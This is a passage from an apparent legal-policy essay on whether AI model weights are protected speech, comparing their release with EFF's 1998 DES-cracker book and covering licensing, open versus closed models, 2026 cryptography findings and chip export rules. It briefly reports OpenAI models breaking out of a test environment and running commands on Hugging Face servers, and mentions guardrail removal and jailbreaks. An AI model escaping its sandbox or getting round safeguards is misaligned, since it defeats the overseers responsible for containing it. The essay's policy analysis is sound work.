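A developer would extend this to weights by arguing that a ban on publishing them stops people from running the model themselves. Rozenshtein accepts that such a ban could sometimes violate users' rights. He notes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the game's object code is not itself speech. But he thinks most users do not need the weights, because they can use a model on a company's servers.

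That answer was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models for everyone. Anthropic could not have done this to people running downloaded copies. But other companies' chatbots kept working, so a judge could reasonably find that users had plenty of alternatives.

EFF's June 2026 statement is closest to this argument. Under the heading "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech", EFF wrote that "freedom of expression requires access to these tools." It was objecting to restrictions on hosted models, so it was mainly defending access to useful software, not claiming that weights express anything. EFF also accepted that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might eventually justify limited regulation. Its more persuasive complaint was that the government had imposed the controls "without clear and fair standards",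 which would be a good objection even if the controls didn't restrict speech.

A right to receive models might not give users much protection. Salib thinks the government needs only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" interest to restrict speech from a speaker who has no First Amendment rights. That standard comes from a 1972 case about a visa for a Belgian Marxist whom American scholars wanted to hear, and courts give the government unusual freedom over immigration. If a court instead saw models as tools for producing speech, Salib expects it to apply intermediate scrutiny. Intermediate scrutiny seems more likely for software that Americans publish for other Americans.

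### How a judge might decide

In a February 2026 case about files for 3D-printed guns, the Third Circuit set out five questions for deciding whether code is speech. The table gives likely answers for two very different releases.

| Question | A company posts the weights of a large chatbot | A researcher publishes a tiny network with notes on each part |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of code is it? | Data that a program loads, closer to object code than to source code | The same |
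| How do people use it? | They run it or train it further | They inspect it and test explanations of how it works |
| Who is communicating with whom? | Mostly a person with a machine | A researcher with other researchers |
| Is its purpose functional or expressive? | Almost entirely functional | Mostly expressive |
| What does it communicate? | Very little that a reader could state from the file alone | How one network does its calculation |

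On these questions, a court would probably rule for the researcher but not for the company. The company's lawyers could reply that a chatbot's function is to produce language, which is much closer to speech than printing a gun is. That distinction is real, but it more directly supports a right to use the chatbot than a right to post the weights file.

Most large American AI companies are in California, outside the Third Circuit. A judge there might avoid deciding whether weights are speech by assuming that the First Amendment applies and upholding the restriction anyway, as Judge Richey did in Phil Karn's case. In January 2025, the Supreme Court similarly assumed without deciding that the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban was subject to First Amendment review, then upheld it under intermediate scrutiny.

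### A release licence under intermediate scrutiny

Suppose Congress requires a federal licence to post the weights of any model that scores high enough on tests of designing biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. Suppose also that a court treats weights as speech.

The two sides would first argue about which test applies. The government would say it is controlling what the model can do, not what it expresses. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein used this argument to defend California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain catastrophic abilities or to take precautions that they probably could not take after publishing the weights. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

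The developer would answer that officials can identify a dangerous chatbot only by reading its answers, so the licence depends on content and needs strict scrutiny. It could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which Americans wanted to teach two terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court used a more demanding test than ordinary intermediate scrutiny because whether the teachers broke the law depended on what they said. A licence based only on the amount of training computation would avoid this problem, but it would cover harmless large models and exempt dangerous small ones.

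If the court chose intermediate scrutiny, it would apply the four-part test from the draft-card case. The government should easily meet two of the parts, because Congress can regulate commerce and exports, and preventing mass killing is an important interest.

The government must also show that its interest is unrelated to suppressing expression. A law about a model's weapons-related abilities should meet this requirement, unless the developer has evidence that officials used it to punish a critic or to block models whose political answers they disliked.

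The remaining part of the test requires that the rule restrict no more speech than is essential. Under current law, the government can meet this requirement without choosing the least restrictive option. The government could argue that the developer can still publish papers and source code and sell access to the model on its own servers. The developer could suggest narrower measures, such as letting vetted researchers download the weights without a licence.

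The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* makes a different objection to testing before release. People modify open models as soon as they can download them, so a federal test of the original "could become obsolete within days". Testers could partly address this by trying to remove the safeguards themselves before grading the model. The objection also partly supports the government, because if developers lose control of published weights, as Khawam points out, a check after release would come too late.

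### What evidence the government would need

Under the version of intermediate scrutiny that Judge Martin described in Peter Junger's case, the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would directly and materially reduce that harm. For model weights, the government would need to show how much more harm people could do with the published weights than with the Internet and the models they can already download. Showing that a model can explain something dangerous would not be enough.

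Researchers can collect some of this evidence. They can give novices a dangerous task, or a safe substitute, and compare those who have the model with those who do not. They can also measure how much it costs to remove a model's safeguards. A record of real attacks that used earlier open models would be even more persuasive.

The government would find it harder to show that the licence would help. If a Chinese company has already posted a model with the same abilities, stopping an American company from posting its own achieves very little. A court following Judge Martin would have to consider this, though Judge Richey refused to in Karn's case. The government's case would therefore be strongest for a model much more capable than any that people can already download.

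Courts would give some deference to the government's predictions of harm. In *Holder*, the Supreme Court accepted officials' judgment that even peaceful training could help terrorists, partly by freeing up a group's resources for violence, without requiring proof that this had happened. In the TikTok case, it also gave weight to predictions about what China might do with Americans' data. Some deference seems unavoidable, because a government that had to wait for a pandemic before regulating a model would act too late to prevent it.

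In *Holder*, though, the Court said this deference did not extend to the government's reading of the First Amendment. The August 2026 ruling for Anthropic shows that a judge may also reject the government's account of the facts. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the judge found that the label was not based on a credible threat and was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the administration's position in contract negotiations. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) covers the same ruling.

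Congress could defend a licensing law much more easily than the Commerce Department could defend a letter to one company. Congress can hold hearings and publish its evidence, and a law that covers every developer is harder to portray as retaliation against one of them.

### Prior restraint and *Freedman v. Maryland*

Requiring a licence before release raises a separate problem, because it would be a prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. If a court required that much proof for weights, the government would almost always lose, because the damage from a model usually depends on what a later user does and is therefore rarely certain or immediate. The exception might be a model that tests had shown could guide an amateur through making a pandemic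 virus.

Courts sometimes allow licensing of speech on easier terms, and the leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland*. Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, although the state admitted that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1965 because a cinema that disagreed with the board had to go to court itself, could not show the film in the meantime, and had no assurance of a quick decision. Many owners would give up. The Court also thought that a censor would be less sensitive to free speech than a judge, because a censor's job is to censor.

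The Court required three safeguards:

1. The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film.
2. The censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and any ban before a court decides must be brief.
3. The court must reach its decision promptly.

The Court pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as an example to follow. It provided for a hearing within a day and a decision within two days after the hearing ended. A judge could hardly assess a large AI model that fast. According to EFF, the government already asks companies to submit models for voluntary cybersecurity testing 30 days before release, and a licensing law could use a similar period. A month's delay is not long for a model that took many months to build, though it would be for a film.

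The government might not need all these safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large park events without providing all of them, because the permit rules did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The city still needed adequate standards and a way for courts to review its decisions. The ruling weakens Judge Fletcher's reasoning in Bernstein's case, since three years earlier she had applied *Freedman* to rules that the government also described as neutral.

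A developer could distinguish the park case because a group without a permit can meet somewhere else or on another day, while a developer without a licence cannot publish its weights anywhere. Grading a model's answers is also more like reviewing the content of a film than managing the use of a park. The precedent a court followed would probably depend on how much discretion the licensing official had.

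A licence requirement under existing export law would be hard to defend under either precedent. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the statute that people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court, although challengers can still bring constitutional claims. The June letter came with no published standard or deadline.

### Vagle's proposal

In October 2026, Vagle proposed building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, which would let Congress write a law before anyone knows whether weights are speech. The proposal is sensible because the protections would burden the government relatively little, and without them it could lose the whole system if a court later decided that weights are speech. A law that already met the *Freedman* requirements would have a much better chance of surviving such a ruling.

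Such a law would need to set published criteria, give officials a deadline, and require the government to prove the danger in court if it wants to block a release. People who disagree about the speech question already support parts of this. Rozenshtein, who thinks weights are generally not speech, called the June letter "standardless". He also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants the government to be able to block dangerous models but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

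The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a model and that Congress then write them into law. The criteria would at least define which abilities trigger a review and how serious a flaw has to be. A judge could also check an official's decision against them.

The main difficulty is that a missed deadline or a hurried ruling could do permanent harm if it allowed weights to be published. When a film censor misses a deadline, a cinema can show the film, but a court can still stop later screenings. For weights, Congress could let a judge extend the ban for a short, fixed time if the government first produced test results showing a specific danger. The extension would fit *Freedman*, which allows a brief restraint while a court decides, but only if judges refused to keep renewing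 it.

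## How does releasing model weights differ in practice from printing a chip design?

EFF's book gave readers instructions for building a machine, whereas a model's weights are much closer to the machine itself. The AI counterpart of the book would be a research paper and the code for training a model, which a reader could use only after spending a lot of money. Weights are ready to run, so they spread more easily than EFF's machine could, and the developer can't repair or switch off the copies. Releasing them can still help people protect themselves, as EFF's book did, but a developer can often give the same warning without releasing anything ready to run.

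### Size

The code in *Cracking DES* filled about 150 pages. A trillion-parameter model would fill 400 million pages if each parameter took one byte, each byte were printed as two characters and each page held 5,000 characters. Some open models are larger. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and The Wire China (2026) puts it at 2.8 trillion parameters. On the same assumptions, K3 would fill about 1.1 billion pages, or more than four million books as long as EFF's.

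Publishers therefore can't use print to export model weights the way EFF did with its code. They also don't need to, because the current export rules treat published weights the same way on paper and online.

The difference in size also affects what a recipient can learn by reading the release. An engineer could read EFF's listings and check them against the specifications in the same book. K3 has too many weights for anyone to read through, so people find out what the model does by running it, which takes hardware.

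### What a recipient needs

A reader who wanted a DES cracker in 1998 had to hire a chip manufacturer and buy the other parts, spending up to $210,000. Bruen expected the price to fall now that a working design existed, and suggested that volunteers could donate parts, expertise and labour. Even then, the builders would have had to wait for their chips, and the finished machine would only have been able to crack DES.

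Someone who downloads weights doesn't have to manufacture anything. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that anyone with "access to the needed computing power" can use an open model however they like, including for cyberattacks. The largest models need a lot of computing power. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which is 175 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop, and a computer has to keep them in fast memory to answer at a useful speed. Just holding the weights would take about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Those chips would probably cost more than EFF's machine did.

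Someone who downloads model weights can rent the hardware to run them by the hour, because data centres already own chips that run any model. They can also pay a hosting company that has already set the model up, and smaller open models run on an ordinary computer. Nobody could rent a DES cracker in 1998, because no company kept a stock of chips that could only search for DES keys. Even so, weights are not always cheaper to use than a printed design.

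The two differ most in how easily they can be copied. Truth on the Market describes weights as "infinitely replicable at nearly zero marginal cost". Building a thousand copies of EFF's machine would have required about 1.5 million custom chips, while a thousand people can download the same weights in an afternoon. Each of them still needs computing power to run the model.

### What the developer gives up

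EFF could not take its design back once volunteers in Europe had scanned it. Moonshot likewise could not disable the copies of K3 that people have downloaded, whatever anyone discovered about the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can still withdraw it. Khawam recounts that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026.

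| | EFF's printed design | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the publisher cut off existing users? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it see what they do? | No | No | Largely, though users can lie about who they are |
| Can users remove safeguards? | It had none | Yes | No, but a jailbreak can sometimes get round them |
| Can users add abilities? | Only by designing and making new chips | Yes, by training it further | Only as far as the developer allows |

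Permanence was less of a problem for EFF because it knew exactly what its chips could do. An AI developer doesn't know everything its model can do, and other people can add abilities after the release. The danger from EFF's design also shrank as organisations stopped using DES, and the book now poses almost no threat. No single remedy would make a model with many abilities harmless in the same way.

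Releasing model weights can lead to a loss of safeguards, which has no counterpart in EFF's case. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, warns that users of open-weight models can remove these guardrails "with minimal effort". Developers can also monitor for abuse, but only on their own servers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), in Washington, made this point about open models, but added that closed providers can monitor use "at least, in theory".

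That qualification was sensible. According to Truth on the Market, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic failed to keep them out, but it could count the accounts and exchanges afterwards, which nobody can do for a model running privately.

Closed developers can also lose control of their models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during a security evaluation and ran commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. Keeping weights private leaves one organisation able to stop a model once somebody notices a problem, but it doesn't make the model safe.

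Users have good reasons to want a model that nobody can switch off. A hospital or start-up that builds on downloaded weights doesn't lose its software when a supplier raises its prices or a government presses the supplier to cut off access. Users have this security only because the developer has given up control, so no release can provide it and also let the developer withdraw a dangerous model.

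### How far open models trail closed ones

The harm a release adds depends partly on how long defenders have had to prepare. The most useful measure of that time is how long open models take to match closed ones.

Few people expected open models to be so close to closed ones until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* later put the performance gap at about 15%. That figure is hard to apply to security, because an attacker cares whether a model can find a particular flaw, not how it scores on average.

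By July 2026 the gap had narrowed. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, was rapidly approaching the best closed ones. K3 came out just over a week later, and within a day it replaced Fable 5 at the top of a closely watched front-end coding leaderboard, the first Chinese model to do so. The leaderboard covers only one kind of programming, so this doesn't mean K3 was better overall. Truth on the Market cites a more cautious judgement, that K3 was "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026, and concludes that the gap may be quarters instead of years.

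How K3 got there is in dispute. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model at industrial scale. If he is right, open developers may be able to follow closed ones closely but not overtake them, and closed companies could lengthen the lag by guarding their services better. Truth on the Market draws the related conclusion that the failure was in the security of an American company's service and had nothing to do with open weights.

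The delay of a few quarters between closed and open models is long enough to help defenders prepare. Security researchers similarly often give a product's maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. With models, however, no one agrees on a release date, and defenders may not know the period has started.

### When a release helps defenders

EFF's argument for publishing relied on two facts besides the weakness of DES. Readers could switch to a cipher with a longer key, and attackers learned little from the book that was not already in Wiener's 1993 paper. If either had been untrue, the argument would have been much weaker.

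Weights come closest to meeting those conditions in cybersecurity, because AI models can find flaws that the software's owners can then fix. R Street's *Model Panic* notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, could discover hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. It also found decades-old flaws in the operating system OpenBSD and the video software FFmpeg. That August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (summarised in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They also said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

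This is good evidence that AI helps defenders, but much weaker evidence that they need the weights. Mythos was a closed model, and Anthropic controlled who could use it. A company can give defenders access to a hosted model first, let them fix the flaws they find, and still cut off anyone who abuses it. EFF could not restrict access this way in 1998, because nobody outside the government would have believed in a machine that only selected people could see.

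The strongest reason for giving defenders their own copies is scale. Truth on the Market argues that a subscription costing $200 a month "cannot serve as the security layer for billions of devices", and that local open models may be the only affordable way to check for phishing messages and review logs on so many machines. Some organisations also can't send confidential records to an outside company. These arguments are convincing for routine tasks, but less so for the most capable models, which most devices couldn't run.

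The same article mentions that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, open-sourced the systems built for its AI Cyber Challenge. Those systems are mainly programs that direct language models to find and repair flaws. They are more like EFF's C code than like model weights, and a developer could publish such tools while keeping its model private.

Supporters of open weights often cite the history of open-source software. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which other companies signed, points out that open-source software supports most of the internet and many American military systems. CFG answers that openness improves ordinary software because a community reviews it, while open weights let users strip out protections. The more important difference may be in how flaws get fixed. A volunteer who spots a bug in source code can write a correction, and every careful user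 installs it. A researcher who finds that an open model will help with an attack can tell the developer, but people who want that help will keep the old version.

Actual misuse of open and closed models is difficult to compare because companies that run closed models can see what their customers do, while someone who misuses a private copy of an open model has no reason to report it. The Hugging Face break-in and the fraudulent accounts both involved closed models, which fits the view in Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) that open systems "are not inherently less secure", but the small number of documented cases involving open models is poor evidence of how much harm there has been.

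Releasing model weights most resembles EFF's publication of its chip design when the model's main dangerous ability is finding flaws that owners can repair, defenders need their own copies, and attackers already have something about as good. The resemblance is weakest when the people at risk couldn't act on the warning, as when a model can help make a biological weapon. Most large models have both kinds of ability, and a developer can't publish the useful ones separately.

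For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with openness depending on a risk assessment and on how safe the developer has shown the model to be. Tech Policy Press also takes a middle position, calling a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but rejecting any exemption from a duty to reduce foreseeable risks. Tiered release seems better than a single rule for all weights, but it depends on testers recognising a dangerous ability before release, when mistakes are still reversible.

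### Would somebody else release it anyway?

R Street argues that officials who restrict one provider may not control an ability, and may only decide who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere. Just Security applies the point to national policy, arguing that most universities, start-ups and governments will never be able to build a leading model, so they will build on open ones. If American companies stop offering open models, these users will turn to Chinese ones, and China's own progress will not slow.

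Anthropic, which keeps its best models closed, agrees with part of this. In its July 2026 statement on open weights, it wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military. Restricting open releases would not affect such a model.

EFF could make the same argument about foreign governments, which did not need its book to build a DES cracker. But for AI, the argument depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best work, which became less certain during 2026. According to CNAS (2026), Reuters reported in July that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that included barring public release. Nine days later Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but Webster notes that he also asked for "security and controllability"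 in the same speech. Webster thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

In October, China announced draft export controls. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes them as a possible change in Beijing's long support for open models, with implications for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to run AI without depending on foreign suppliers. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, had already predicted that China's most powerful models would probably not stay freely downloadable. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) judged that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so.

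If China restricted releases, an American company that published a leading model would add more to the risk, because it could no longer say that equally good Chinese weights were about to appear. The release would also be more useful, because start-ups and research institutions around the world would need to replace models they had come to rely on. CFG already warns Europeans that adopting Chinese models uncritically would swap one dependency for another. Beijing could not take back K3 or anything else already online, so existing users would at worst be stuck with ageing models.

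### The cryptography findings of 2026

The closest recent parallel to EFF's decision involves findings about ciphers rather than model weights. In 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, although replacements existed, and had to decide how much to publish.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new method of signing digital messages. The other worked on shortened versions of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic had little reason to keep them secret.

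The cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed the timing. Willison (2026) quotes him as observing that the world was already moving from older public-key ciphers to post-quantum ones, designed to withstand quantum computers. Attacks found now could shape the choice of replacements. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard mathematical problems that such ciphers rely on.

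Later findings were more serious. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had reported them to the government. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not give details of their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

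Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request by 4 December, and the joint statement the next day announced no pause.

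In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) adds that Google also reported faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent. None of the companies had broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them paused, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after reviews it keeps quiet. If so, officials may already be deciding some questions about release before anyone outside hears of the model.

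Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, accepted in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give people time to respond. But she objected to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that mathematics will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses, but her view was mainstream among cryptographers long before the company existed.

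EFF warned the public by winning the contest, and it also published the design. Anthropic and OpenAI gave a warning and named a safe replacement, but withheld the equivalent of the design. The warning and the replacement are enough for most users, because a bank, for example, can move to the post-quantum standards without knowing how the attack on its old cipher works. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier schedule.

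Because the companies keep their methods secret, outsiders have to accept their word that the threat is not immediate, a problem EFF would have recognised. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) takes the statement as a strong sign that no sudden collapse is coming, but nobody without the methods can test that or work out which systems to replace first. In 1997 officials gave Congress assurances about DES that turned out to be badly misleading. The government's incentives look different this time, since on 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography for national security systems.

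The companies still have the better argument for withholding their methods. EFF published an obvious attack on a cipher that users could replace. The 2026 weaknesses are mathematical discoveries that attackers may not have made, and the affected systems are so widespread that replacing them will take years. Publishing the attack now would help attackers far more than EFF's book did.

The same reasoning counts against releasing the weights of any model that can find such weaknesses, because anyone running a copy could use it to rediscover them. Both companies say they are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. They can do this only while they control the weights. But they also point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and open models have recently been a few quarters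 behind. If an open model catches up on that schedule, the companies' secrecy will have lasted about as long as they need to replace their own cryptography, and organisations that started replacing theirs later will still be exposed.

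## Could an AI chip design be published, and how much would it give its readers?

As of early December 2026, a company that owns the design of an AI accelerator, a chip for training or running AI models, could probably post most of the design online without an export licence. Few readers could do much with it. To build the machine described in *Cracking DES*, a reader needed about $210,000 and a manufacturer willing to take a small order. Only a few very advanced factories can make a leading accelerator, and American export rules restrict whom they can supply.

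### From architecture to finished chip

Designers start with the architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip has, and how it connects to other chips. Engineers then describe the circuits in VHDL or a similar language, Verilog. They spend months simulating this code, because a mistake costs far more to fix once the chip has been made.

Software then translates the code into a list of logic gates and the connections between them. More software places the gates and routes the wires, which produces the physical layout. Both steps depend on a process design kit from the foundry, a company that makes chips other firms have designed. The kit describes, among other things, how the foundry's transistors behave and how closely wires can run together. For advanced processes, foundries give the kit only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Engineers have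 to redo the layout to move a design to another foundry.

A mask maker turns the layout into a set of masks, which are plates carrying the pattern for each layer of the chip. The foundry uses them in hundreds of manufacturing steps, which take around three months. Someone then has to package the chip, which for most large accelerators means mounting it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory that only a few companies make.

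| Stage | Result | What it needs from a foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A specification | Rough estimates of speed and size |
| Circuit description | VHDL or Verilog code | Almost nothing |
| Translation into gates | A list of gates and connections | A library of standard gates |
| Layout | The pattern for every layer | The full process design kit |
| Masks and fabrication | Wafers full of chips | The factory itself |
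| Packaging | A finished chip | A packaging line, at the foundry or another firm |

EFF's book went only as far as the second row, giving the chip's specification and VHDL code but no layout or masks. This was enough in 1998 because EFF's chip was a gate array. A gate array's manufacturer makes wafers of identical, unconnected transistors in advance, and each customer pays only for the wiring on top. Several companies sold gate arrays, and a reader could have taken the VHDL to any of them.

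### What a leading chip costs

In 2018 the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that designing a 5-nanometre chip cost about $540 million, nearly 7,000 times EFF's $80,000 budget for design, integration and testing. ("5-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing processes, and newer generations have smaller numbers.) The estimate is for a complex chip and includes software, and companies that reuse existing circuits spend much less. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in 2024 that the company had spent about $10 billion developing its Blackwell generation of accelerators.

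A published design could therefore save its readers a lot of engineering work. But much of the design cost comes from laying out the chip for one foundry's process and checking the result, and a reader who used a different foundry would have to pay for that again. If AI tools make chip design cheaper, a published design will save its readers less.

### What the owner could publish

The Commerce Department's control list covers advanced chips under ECCN 3A090, computers that contain them under 4A090, and the technology for developing or producing the chips under 3E001. It also covers some chip design software. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists design software for combining several pieces of silicon into one chip.

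A company that e-mailed an accelerator's circuit code to a Chinese customer would need a licence. If it posted the same code for everyone, the publication exclusion would take the code out of the EAR, as it does for model weights. In 1998, the export status of EFF's chip design was in doubt because it was unclear whether VHDL counted as software. That question matters much less under this exclusion.

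Encryption could still complicate a release. Many accelerators contain circuits that encrypt data, and the control list has separate entries for AI chips with encryption features. If officials treated the code for those circuits as encryption software, the owner could publish it but would have to notify the government if the encryption was non-standard. The Commerce Department could also write a new exception to keep controlling published layouts that are ready for a mask maker, as it did for machine-ready gun files.

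Publishing a design would not exempt chips made from it from export controls. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can be subject to the EAR if its manufacturer used certain American technology, software or tools. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the government kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips when it revised the controls in November. Other provisions restrict how Americans can support advanced chip production in China, so an engineer who had lawfully posted a design might still need a licence to help a Chinese factory make chips from it.

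### Why nobody else could publish it

Leading accelerator designs stay private mainly because their owners treat them as trade secrets, not because of export law. Trade secrets are valuable only while competitors don't have them. A 2016 federal law lets an owner sue anyone who improperly takes or discloses a trade secret, and stealing one can be a crime. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing files that included details of the company's AI chips.

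Even the owner couldn't publish everything. The layout would reveal confidential information from the foundry's design kit, and most large chips include circuits licensed from other companies. The owner's contracts forbid it to disclose either. In practice, it could release at most the specification and the circuit code it wrote itself, which is roughly what EFF printed. It could keep its patents, so readers might still need permission to make the chip. EFF's readers didn't need its permission because it had put its design in the public domain.

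Someone who posted a stolen design could try a free speech defence, but courts have been unsympathetic. The DVD program in Corley's case was also the subject of a trade-secret suit in California. In 2003 the state's supreme court held that the First Amendment does not bar a judge from stopping someone from publishing a trade secret. The next year an appeals court lifted the order against publishing the program, because it was widely available online and no longer a secret. A chip company that acted quickly could probably get a leaked design taken down, but it would have little chance once copies had spread.

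### RISC-V

The longest-running political fight over published chip technology is about RISC-V, an open instruction set. An instruction set defines the basic commands a processor can carry out and the binary code for each one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started RISC-V in 2010, and anyone can design a processor that uses it without paying a fee. Meta has used RISC-V processors inside its AI accelerators. But RISC-V is much less than a chip design, because a company that adopts it still has to go through every stage in the table above.

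The organisation that maintains RISC-V began as an American foundation. In 2020 it moved to Switzerland and became RISC-V International, after some members worried that American trade policy might cut them off. The move probably reassured foreign members more than it changed their legal position, because the published specification was already outside the EAR and American engineers must follow American law wherever the organisation is registered.

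In October 2023, several members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. The Standard's *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground* quotes Marco Rubio, then a senator, as saying that China was developing open-source chip architecture "to dodge our sanctions". Senator Mark Warner feared that export law could not deal with open-source technology in chips or AI, and said "a dramatic paradigm shift is needed".

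An obvious objection to restricting RISC-V is that its specification is already public. Tech Wire Asia's *Do RISC-V restrictions signal the failure of the US export controls* (2023) quotes an analyst who said the government could stop American firms from working with Chinese ones in RISC-V International, but anyone could still find the instruction set online. The article also reports that the industry shipped more than 10 billion RISC-V chips in 2022, about half of them from China. HotHardware's *RISC-V Issues Open Standards Warning As US Lawmakers Mull Restrictions* reports that RISC-V International defended open standards in an open letter.

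Some lawmakers kept pressing the issue, and in November 2023 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) wrote to the commerce secretary that "urgent action is needed" to keep American know-how from contributing to China's use of RISC-V. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that existing controls focused on hardware and did not cover chip architectures "except in narrow circumstances".

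The Commerce Department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and considering whether it could address them effectively. Free Malaysia Today's *US reviews risks of China’s use of RISC-V chip technology* (2024) reports that the department also wanted to avoid harming American companies in international RISC-V groups. Earlier controls on 5G technology had hindered American firms in a similar position.

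Senators raised the issue again in a September 2025 letter released by the Office of Senator Warner (2025). They acknowledged that open science has benefits and that the Bureau of Industry and Security had historically treated most open-source technology as outside the EAR. But they warned that China's leaders saw open-source technology as a way around export controls.

As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have restricted RISC-V, and its official summary of the November chip rule does not mention the standard. A licence requirement for working with Chinese engineers would be easier to defend in court than a ban on the specification, because it could target private technical help. But it would do little to slow China, because Chinese companies could keep using the published standard. American companies would also lose some of their influence over future versions.

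### Open accelerator designs

Some complete accelerator designs are already public, though they are small. In 2017 Nvidia published NVDLA, an accelerator from one of its chips for self-driving cars, including the Verilog code and a simulator. The export rules score a chip by its "total processing performance", which is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The largest standard version of NVDLA does 2,048 eight-bit multiply-and-add steps per clock tick. At a billion ticks a second, it would score about 33. In October 2023 the Bureau set the main threshold for controlled chips at 4,800, and Nvidia's H200 scores nearly 16,000.

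Researchers at Berkeley have published Gemmini, a program that generates designs for AI accelerators of different sizes. Intel has made test chips from Gemmini designs on a 22-nanometre process, and Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest chip foundry, has made them on a 16-nanometre process. The researchers had access to those foundries, but the published code does not give its readers that access.

Even the foundry's part can be published. In 2020 Google and SkyWater, an American foundry, released a process design kit for a 130-nanometre process, and students and hobbyists have since used it to make hundreds of small chips. But that process dates from around 2001, and SkyWater had few secrets left to protect.

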